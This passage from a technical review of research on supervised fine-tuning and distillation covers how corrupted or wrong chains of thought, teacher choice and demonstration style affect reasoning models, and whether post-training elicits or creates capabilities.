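| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
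| No thinking steps, only the final write-up | 13.3 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 10.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

The researchers give the base model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%. Measured from 54.2%, training on correct solutions raised the average by about 12 points, and training on solutions with wrong answers raised it by about 9, roughly three quarters as much. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, removing a fifth of the sentences with words like "wait" led to a lower average (62.3%) than removing half of them (65.9%), probably by chance.

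A short calculation helps explain how a model can learn from text in which most digits are random. Suppose the correct digit is 7. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, a 7 still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, because one in ten random digits is a 7. Every other digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model that learned these frequencies exactly would still rank 7 far ahead. When all digits are random, each one, including the correct digit, appears 10% of the time. The calculation leaves out the damage to earlier digits, on which the correct digit may depend. Still, it suggests that the model tolerates random errors because they are spread evenly across the other digits, and the collapse to 2.7% shows that numerical content matters.

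A wrong final answer is a milder kind of damage, since most of the solution may be sound. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. They trained four student models on the 22,222 correct solutions and, separately, on the 25,778 wrong ones. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain that the correct ones did. Qwen3-4B-Base, which has only been pretrained, rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with correct solutions and to 43.2% with wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a larger gap, rising from 17.5% to 29.2% with correct solutions and to 26.7% with wrong ones.

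The students also improved on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions. If it had mainly memorised answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

Many of these wrong solutions were nearly right. One task was to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Neighbouring terms cancel and leave 502. The wrong solution uses the same cancellation but starts from the wrong index and gets 503/2. Yu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies best to local errors like this one and may not hold for reasoning that breaks down completely.

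A solution can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times each, missed the six with only one, and still got the correct answer, 9. The researchers judged four of ten solutions by this model with correct answers to be fundamentally flawed, and found only minor problems in six of ten with wrong answers.

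### Why flawed model-written solutions can beat human ones

Chandra and colleagues took models that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned them on solutions written by people or by Gemma-2-27B-IT. On MATH (competition problems), Gemma-2-2B reached 17% after training on human solutions, 19% on the larger model's wrong solutions and 23% on its correct ones. On GSM8K (school-level word problems), the figures were 29%, 40% and 38%, with 594 demonstrations of each kind. The researchers report the highest test accuracy reached during each run, so two-point gaps are weak evidence, but the 11-point gap between human and wrong model solutions on GSM8K is stronger evidence.

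Their explanation is that model-written text is more familiar to the student. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the model-written ones. To test the explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% when trained on the paraphrases, compared with 30% when trained on the originals and 34% when trained on the larger model's own correct solutions.

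However, familiar wording is not enough. The researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. These were just as familiar to the student, with a starting loss of 0.59, but training on them lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 12% to 8%. Correctness also mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Three students scored 16% to 21% after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. One faulty operation is enough to miss the target, so wrong solutions are rarely sound apart from a small mistake.

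### Steps out of order

Li, Cao and colleagues used a language model to split each chain of thought into steps wherever it backtracked, checked something or changed approach, so that they could disrupt the order. They left the final write-up untouched. Deleting all the steps lowered the student's average score to 49.5%, below the base model's. Because deletion also shortens the text, they also tested replacing the steps with ones from other correct solutions, which kept the length about the same. This lowered the average further, to 44.5%. Shuffling the steps within each solution preserved only about 2 of the 12 points gained from training on intact solutions.

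These students had learned the style of a reasoning model. Over 92% of the responses from models trained on shuffled steps opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on solutions with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the base model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, slightly below the base model's.

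Shuffling can put a step before the result it relies on, so the student learns to state results for which it has no grounds. The experiment therefore shows that each step has to follow from the text before it. It provides less evidence about the value of checking and backtracking in particular.

The words that announce a check seem to matter less. Removing every sentence that contained them lowered the score by only 3.3 points, perhaps because much of the checking survived in other sentences. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a few cases that suggest the words matter more than this. After a filter removed "Wait" tokens from the training data, the student model could no longer correct itself, and in one case it made an arithmetic error and then went into a loop. But the filter targeted whole stretches of text rather than single words, and a few cases are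 weaker evidence than averages over hundreds of problems.

Changing the loss gives better evidence on this point. Wu and colleagues had improved SFT on mathematics by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which gives improbable tokens less weight. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the demonstrations. On short NuminaMath solutions, averaging 426 tokens, this kind of loss raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, from 19.9% to 33.9%. On long chains of thought, averaging 9,062 tokens, it lowered the score from 46.4% to 17.0%, and the model's answers doubled in length to about 29,000 tokens. Long demonstrations contain many turns, such as "maybe" and "alternatively", to which the model assigns low probability. A loss that gives such tokens little weight probably fails to teach the model when to change approach and when to stop.

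### What ten examples can teach

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, argue that SFT on mathematics mostly teaches a format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has only been pretrained, on ten ordinary step-by-step solutions, going through them twenty times. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. They then damaged the ten examples:

- Wrong final answers: 62.6%
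- Shuffled steps: 52.4%
- Garbled characters: 51.6%
- Reasoning paired with a mismatched solution: 46.7%
- Final answers with no steps: 8.3%

A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues cites this as evidence that SFT may mainly lead models to imitate a format. Format explains a lot of the result, since ten examples can hardly teach much mathematics and the student came close to the official instruction-tuned version of the same model. The cited study also reports two different scores for the base model on the same benchmark, 21.6% in one comparison and 37.5% in another, which suggests that the score depended on how the model presented its answers.

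The damaged examples suggest that content matters too, because mismatched solutions kept the step-by-step format but lost two thirds of the gain. Format also did little for some models. With the same ten examples, DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9% to 10.2% and Mistral-7B from 3.7% to 3.9%.

Learning a format cannot account for the gains from training on long chains of thought. Li, Cao and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned model that already wrote out its steps. Training it on long chains of thought raised its OlympiadBench score from 47.6% to 58.5%, while training it on short NuminaMath solutions lowered the score to 36.4%. Yang and colleagues, however, found no benefit from increasing the number of examples per source from 10 to as many as 2,500, which is what one would expect if the model had only a format to learn.

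### Two teachers with correct answers

Correct demonstrations can also differ in value. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to the same roughly 500,000 problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and trained four models on each set. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

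| Student | Trained on R1's solutions | Trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The students fitted R1's solutions much more closely, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 against about 0.6, but they solved fewer new problems. Neither more training steps nor a higher limit on answer length closed the gap. Familiarity therefore cannot be a general measure of how good a demonstration is, though it may help explain the results with human and model-written solutions.

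Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference between the students to how their teachers reason. They had another model label each step in the teachers' solutions. In R1's solutions, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued a line of deduction. For gpt-oss-120b, the shares were 22.5% and 74.6%. R1 followed one new idea immediately with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. The students picked up these habits, and those trained on R1 sometimes returned to ideas they had abandoned.

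Filtering the data gives more direct support. Training Qwen3-8B on the half of R1's solutions with the fewest branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", raised its average score from 57.4% to 59.6%. Training on the half with the most gave 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the score to 54.5%, so length was not the problem. The best of these filters closed less than half of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers, so other differences between them may also matter.

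Sun and colleagues proposed that scores on the 2024 AIME are limited to 65% on the Hard tier and almost nothing on the four hardest problems. In these results, Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained version of the model they studied, reached 82.0% on the exam with gpt-oss-120b as teacher. A model held to both limits could not score that high, so an older student model can exceed at least one of them, unless test questions leaked into the training data.

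### Small students and strong teachers

A student model can also fail to learn from good demonstrations. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) concludes that small models may learn more from short chains of thought, or from smaller teachers, than from long solutions by strong teachers. On most measures, mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone.

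Yu, Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a teacher in two modes, one that answers directly and one that first writes a long chain of thought. Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 6.9% to 26.5% when trained on the direct solutions, but only to 20.9% when trained on the long ones. Qwen3-4B-Base did better with the long solutions, reaching 46.5% compared with 42.8% for the direct ones. The smaller model still learned from the long solutions, but less than it did from the simpler ones.

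How much a student model can learn from worked solutions seems to depend on the teacher and the amount of data as well as on the student's size. Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on 17,000 of R1's solutions barely helped Llama-3.1-8B on OlympiadBench, and that Gemma2-27B, more than three times as large, also gained little. But Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% after training on gpt-oss-120b's solutions.

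### Telling a procedure from a copied style

A student model that has learned to check its work should catch errors it would otherwise have missed. If it has only copied the style, it will write "Wait" and carry on as before. Counting such words therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned to check, and final accuracy is only indirect evidence.

The comparison between ordered and shuffled steps is the strongest evidence that students learn more than style. Both sets of demonstrations contain the same steps, wording and topics. Students trained on either set write long answers in which they repeatedly reconsider their work, but only the ordered set raises accuracy much. Students must therefore also learn how one step depends on another. The researchers scored only final answers, so the experiment cannot show whether any particular check found a mistake.

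Another sign that a model has learned a procedure would be that it puts more effort into harder problems. The student model trained by Li, Cao and colleagues wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH-500 and 16,000 on the harder AIME. However, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), which compares models with people on six kinds of reasoning task, finds that distilled students copy their teacher's wordiness but not its ability to tell which problems are hard. Answer length alone can't show whether a student has learned a procedure, because a model also writes more when it is stuck.

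Learning a new style can even keep a model from using abilities it still has. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that became worse after training on another model's outputs. A little training to restore their original way of reasoning, on material unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance, so the ability had evidently survived. The post tentatively attributes the decline to the models being bad at using the borrowed style.

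A more direct test separates the situation that calls for a method from the words that usually accompany it. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) varies an angle of a triangle and asks models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies. Some versions mention a "right angle" even though the angle is not 90 degrees. A model that knows the rule should go by the angle, and the paper uses the responses to illustrate how models overlook premises such as the angle's size. A similar test for checking would plant an error in a half-finished solution and compare how often models trained on ordered steps and models trained on shuffled steps repair it.

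## Does fine-tuning add ability or bring out what pretraining left?

A student model that learns to check its work may have gained an ability, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already there. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, their term for the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

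They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a purely pretrained model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, using SFT without RL. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The workers also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from another collection. But the prompts asked for things like travel plans and parenting advice, where being fluent and well organised counts for a lot, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems.

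### Prompting instead of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of alignment by comparing a chat model with its pretrained version token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 questions. At each position, they gave the pretrained version the question and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The chat model's token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and the openings of apologies and safety warnings.

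They then tried to get the same behaviour without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total, before the user's question. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral-7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The prompt also beat fine-tuning on Llama-2-70B (4.74 against 4.67), but not on the weaker Llama-2-7B (4.33 against 4.47).

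Since a prompt changes no parameters, the pretrained models must already have been able to give answers of this quality. This is good evidence for the hypothesis for chat. The token counts are weaker evidence, because the pretrained model was always continuing the chat model's text, so its own choice of token never affected what came next. In a 500-token solution to a mathematics problem, the two models could agree on 99.8% of the tokens and differ only on the one that sets up the equation, and the pretrained model would still get the problem wrong. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need fine-tuning.

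### Imitation in 2023 and distillation since

If fine-tuning teaches only style, training a weak model on a strong model's answers should make it sound better without making it more capable. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found almost exactly this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

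The imitation model copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the imitation model had to explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Its answer had ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

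In a more successful experiment from the same study, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Pairs similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

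ChatGPT scored 31%, so the larger student closed most of the gap on this one test. However, the pairs may mainly have taught it how to retrieve and phrase facts it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one kind of behaviour is feasible, but that matching ChatGPT in general would take enormous amounts of data or a better base model.

Distillation has achieved much more since then, largely under those conditions. Developers now train on written-out reasoning and test on reasoning, and they start from much better base models. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), lists a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after SFT on 800,000 demonstrations. OpenAI's o1-preview, a proprietary reasoning model from 2024, scored 44.6%. By September 2026, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*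 (2026) treated it as established that SFT alone, on a stronger model's reasoning, can make smaller models competitive.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much training on reasoning adds to training on answers alone. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, solved 0.76% of GSM8K's school-level problems before fine-tuning and 3.43% after training on questions with only their answers. After training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, it solved 52% to 55%. A starting score below 1% suggests that the model often failed to answer in a usable form, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. But the bare answers also showed the model what to produce, and they helped very little. On the harder MATH problems, the model solved 1.0% before fine-tuning, 11.3% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning, so the reasoning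 added much less there.

### Scores that keep rising

One prediction of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it usually does not. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on one task at a time, with up to 10,000 examples, and found that accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

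P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 10, for example, the factor would be about 1.26, enough to take a score of 40% to 50%. The rule has to break down eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held over the range they tested.

They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on 1,000 examples. The version trained on LIMA's examples solved 14.7% of GSM8K, and the version trained on GSM8K's training problems solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the test problems, it rated the first version's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. It evidently favored chatty answers even when they were wrong, which casts doubt on preference ratings as evidence of mathematical ability. On factual questions that required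 several steps, however, GPT-4o mostly favored the more accurate version.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes to find out what improved with more data. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500, so the later examples taught more than formatting.

However, a model that makes fewer mistakes may have only become more reliable, without gaining a new ability. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, writing that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. Their results are evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough, but the ability could still have come from pretraining.

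### How many bits does a task take?

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) separate these two ideas by measuring how much information a person has to add to a model to reach a given score. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches the target:

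C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Suppose the task is school mathematics and the target is 90%. A program that starts from nothing must contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and calculate, so it will be very long. A program that can call a language model can leave most of this to the model, whose size does not count towards the program's length. C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that can call the model, where T is the task, δ is the target and θ stands for the model's parameters. The difference between this length and that of the shortest program without the model is the amount of information the model holds about the task.

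In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in the definition. A short program may be enough for a good score even if the last few points require far more information.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built working programs and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt with examples, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and others contained ready-made changes to the model's parameters. The researchers used the model itself to compress any text in a program, which takes −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. This is the SFT loss in a different unit, so demonstrations to which the model assigns high probability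 take up little space.

On GSM8K, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, its code took up 3,704 bits, leaving about 80 bytes for the compressed prompt. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones scored hardly any higher.

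The training examples were not enough without pretraining. When the researchers applied the same methods to Olmo3-7B with random parameters, its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. This doesn't show that the pretrained model already had the ability, because pretraining may only have enabled it to learn from the examples.

For SmolLM3, a pretrained model with three billion parameters, the score on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training (the further training that developers apply to a pretrained model), making the program longer than about 10⁴ bits had little effect, and the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

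That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the collapse is uncertain. Every measured length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist, and the bound for SmolLM3 looks very loose. Its three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program essentially replaced all of them. The researchers put their whole GSM8K training set at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should produce nearly the same parameters and be less than a thousandth as long. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best score, so its reduction was about 500-fold, compared with several million-fold for SmolLM3.

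The researchers point out that the post-training data for both models also included GSM8K's training problems or questions derived from them. A short prompt may work well on a model that has already been trained on this type of problem, so the collapse may be smaller on tasks that post-training did not cover. Olmo3's post-training also included RL, so its results can't be attributed to SFT alone.

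Even an accurate program length would not show that an ability was already present. A ten-digit code for a safe takes only 33 bits to write down, but someone without it can't open the safe. The length measures how much information is missing, and even a small amount can be very hard to find.

### What a model can reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper without experiments by Li and Liu (2026), bases its distinction on how hard a behaviour is to find. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits capability when it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creates capability when it enlarges the set. Both SFT and RL can do either, depending on where the training examples come from.

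Their analysis treats post-training as reweighting. Under ideal conditions, training that balances a preference for certain responses against staying close to the base model gives

q\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(−E(x, y)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and q\* is the probability after training. E, which they call energy by analogy with physics, is low for responses that the training favours. A larger β keeps q\* closer to p₀, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. For SFT, they choose E so that the exponential factor equals p_demo/p₀, a response's share of the demonstrations divided by its probability under the base model.

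Suppose a base model uses one method for a certain type of problem in 1 attempt out of 100 and another method in 1 out of 10 million. Fine-tuning the model to use the first method half of the time would require raising that method's probability by a factor of 50. Doing the same for the second method, in a separate experiment, would require a factor of 5 million. The corresponding energies, −3.9β and −15.4β, are both finite, so the formula can describe either change as reweighting.

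As the base model's probability approaches zero, the required factor grows without limit. At exactly zero, no factor can produce a positive probability. Li and Liu treat zero probability as the theoretical boundary between elicitation and creation. But language models give nearly every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so in practice the boundary depends on how many attempts a person can make. The next table gives the chance of seeing each method at least once.

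| Number of attempts | Method used 1 time in 100 | Method used 1 time in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.00016% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | practically 100% | 63% |

In 1,000 attempts, the model would probably produce the first method at least once, but not the second. In RL with 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's training of R1, the first method would appear on about one question in seven and the second on about one in 625,000, so RL would almost never have a chance to reward the second.

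SFT does not require the model to find a rare method by chance, because a demonstration can show the method directly. SFT may therefore still work where the formula breaks down, but in those cases it no longer makes sense to describe the training as amplifying something the model already does.

These calculations make sense only for a type of behaviour, such as solving a counting problem by cases, not for an exact text. If a model gave each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.81, the whole text would have a probability of about 1 in 10⁹¹. By that standard, almost every long answer would be out of reach, including those the model routinely writes. Researchers therefore have to decide which texts count as the same behaviour, and a broader definition makes the behaviour look more accessible.

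A rare behaviour can also consist of common parts. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in five, it completes the whole solution about once in 10 million attempts. If fine-tuning raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model completes the solution 11% of the time. Li and Liu would say that such a solution lies behind a barrier before training, and they expect that getting past it usually takes search, feedback on individual steps or tools. Demonstrations of the steps might also work. Whether to call the result elicitation or creation depends on whether one looks at the steps, which the model could already sometimes do, or the whole solution, which it almost never completed.

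### Can demonstrations bring in something new?

Yang, who also worked on s1, takes a stronger position than Zhou and colleagues. A thousand demonstrations were enough to produce a strong reasoning model, so in Yang's view the ability to reason must already have been in the pretrained parameters. About half of the answers in s1's training set were wrong, which suggests that the model learned patterns of reasoning rather than correct results. Yang concludes that no kind or amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never provided, and that developers who want much better models have to improve pretraining.

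If "elicit" means bringing out what is already there, this is true by definition. The more important claim is that post-training cannot add a capability, and s1 is limited evidence for that. Its base model had already gone through instruction tuning, so some of its ability may have come from there. The thousand long solutions s1 was trained on came from a stronger model and also contain a lot of information. In Yang's comparison, the model trained on 800,000 demonstrations scored over 20 points higher on AIME than s1, and Yang leaves open whether 1,000 demonstrations could match it.

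The main reply, from Li and Liu, is that imitation is only as limited as the demonstrations being imitated. A demonstration can come from a stronger model, a long search or a program that used tools, and it may contain something the student model would never have produced. Suppose someone picks a 20-digit number at random and fine-tunes a model to recite it on request. The base model would guess the number about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and nothing in its pretraining could have contained it, yet fine-tuning can make the model recite it reliably. Fine-tuning can therefore add an arbitrary string, but it is harder to judge whether it adds general skills, because a new skill nearly always builds on older ones.

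Another chapter of Yang's thesis shows a model acquiring new knowledge after its original pretraining. Yang had GPT-4 turn 265 articles and short books into 455 million tokens of text about the people, things and ideas in them, then trained the pretrained Llama 3 8B on this text. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the original works, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Yang calls this continued pretraining, so it does not contradict the claim about post-training. But the model learned by predicting the next token, just as it does in SFT. The two differ in the type and amount of text, so any limit on SFT that depends on this difference comes from the data rather than the training method.

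Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count bits or attempts. Picking out a response with probability 1 in 100 takes about 7 bits of information, and picking out one with probability 1 in 10 million takes about 23. The rarer response therefore takes about three and a half times as many bits, but 100,000 times as many attempts on average. Training a model to produce it looks like a small adjustment by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, while a researcher with a budget of 1,000 samples would call it a new capability.

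Whether a gain counts as elicitation or creation depends just as much on how much training is allowed. If a thousand demonstrations are allowed, s1's gain is elicitation, because everything it could do was already within its base model's reach before training. The same gain might be creation if only sampling from the unchanged model is allowed. Existing results often can't settle even the narrower question of whether sampling alone would have been enough. In Sun and colleagues' study, the base model failed all eight attempts at half of the Medium problems on the 2024 AIME, which a thousand demonstrations then made easy. Eight straight failures are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 31% on any one of those problems.

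## Does fine-tuning widen the range of problems a model can ever solve?

Researchers get better evidence than eight failed attempts by letting the base model try each problem hundreds of times and comparing its pass@k at large k with the trained model's. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves, training seems to have widened its range. By this test, SFT on a strong teacher's reasoning has widened the range of several models. Long training on short, uniform solutions can widen the range at first and then narrow it.

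### Hundreds of attempts

More attempts reduce the uncertainty but never remove it. After 200 straight failures on a problem, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. The range of problems a model appears able to solve therefore depends on how many attempts researchers sample.

A solution may also be missing only because the model never starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, and they grouped the solutions by their first number and operator. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model, with RL. In 320 attempts per puzzle, the final model never used 28 of the groups it had used earlier in training. But when the researchers supplied the first number and operator, the model completed a valid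 solution from the missing group 53% of the time.

Lucky guesses instead overstate what a model can solve, especially when the answer is a number. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning. Among the rest, the model had at least one valid solution to five of the six rarely solved problems that they could judge.

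Such judgements are difficult. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about a town of 900 people, which asks how many own all four of the listed items. After two failed attempts in the same answer, the model uses a sound method but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73.

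RL makes a model's answers more alike, which could lower its pass@k even if it has lost no ability. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature, which controls randomness, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation at large k

Yue and colleagues compared base Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved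 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
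| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, when the range of problems the model could solve hardly changed. By step 450, its pass@256 had fallen by about five points, or roughly 43 problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL of this kind cannot extend a model's range beyond that of its base model. But three of the six RL algorithms they compared on these problems finished at 69.2% to 69.7%, marginally above the base model.

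By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned new patterns of reasoning from the teacher's solutions.

However, the distilled model can use more computation than the base model in the same number of attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, and its distilled version can reason for several times as long. Some of the extra range may therefore come from reasoning that is too long for the base model to do in a single attempt.

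### Counting different solutions

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves but doesn't distinguish between different ways of solving them. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) examined the solutions themselves in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They used models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each in four versions: the pretrained model, one trained by RL, one trained by SFT on R1's solutions, and one trained by SFT and then RL. Each version made 256 attempts at every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from AMC 2023, an easier competition.

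The researchers separated correct answers from incorrect ones, grouped similar answers by how many short character sequences each pair shared, and counted each group as a distinct path. RL greatly reduced the number of incorrect paths and usually reduced the number of correct ones. SFT increased the number of correct paths but left many incorrect ones. When RL followed SFT, it mostly removed incorrect paths. The same pattern appeared on programming problems.

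Correct paths increase after SFT partly because the model gives more correct answers. A base model that answers correctly 5 times out of 256 can have at most 5 correct paths, while a model with 100 correct answers can have up to 100. Two answers that use the same method may also be counted as separate paths because they word it differently and so share few characters. The decrease after RL is more convincing, because RL-trained models gave more correct answers and still had fewer correct paths. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with more correct paths after RL.

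A second analysis went down to single steps. Matsutani and colleagues cut the answers into sentences and sorted the sentences by meaning into 2,000 groups, each of which they treated as one type of step. They then ranked the steps by how often each model used them. The frequency X of the step at rank R fell off roughly as

X(R) ∝ e^(−λR)

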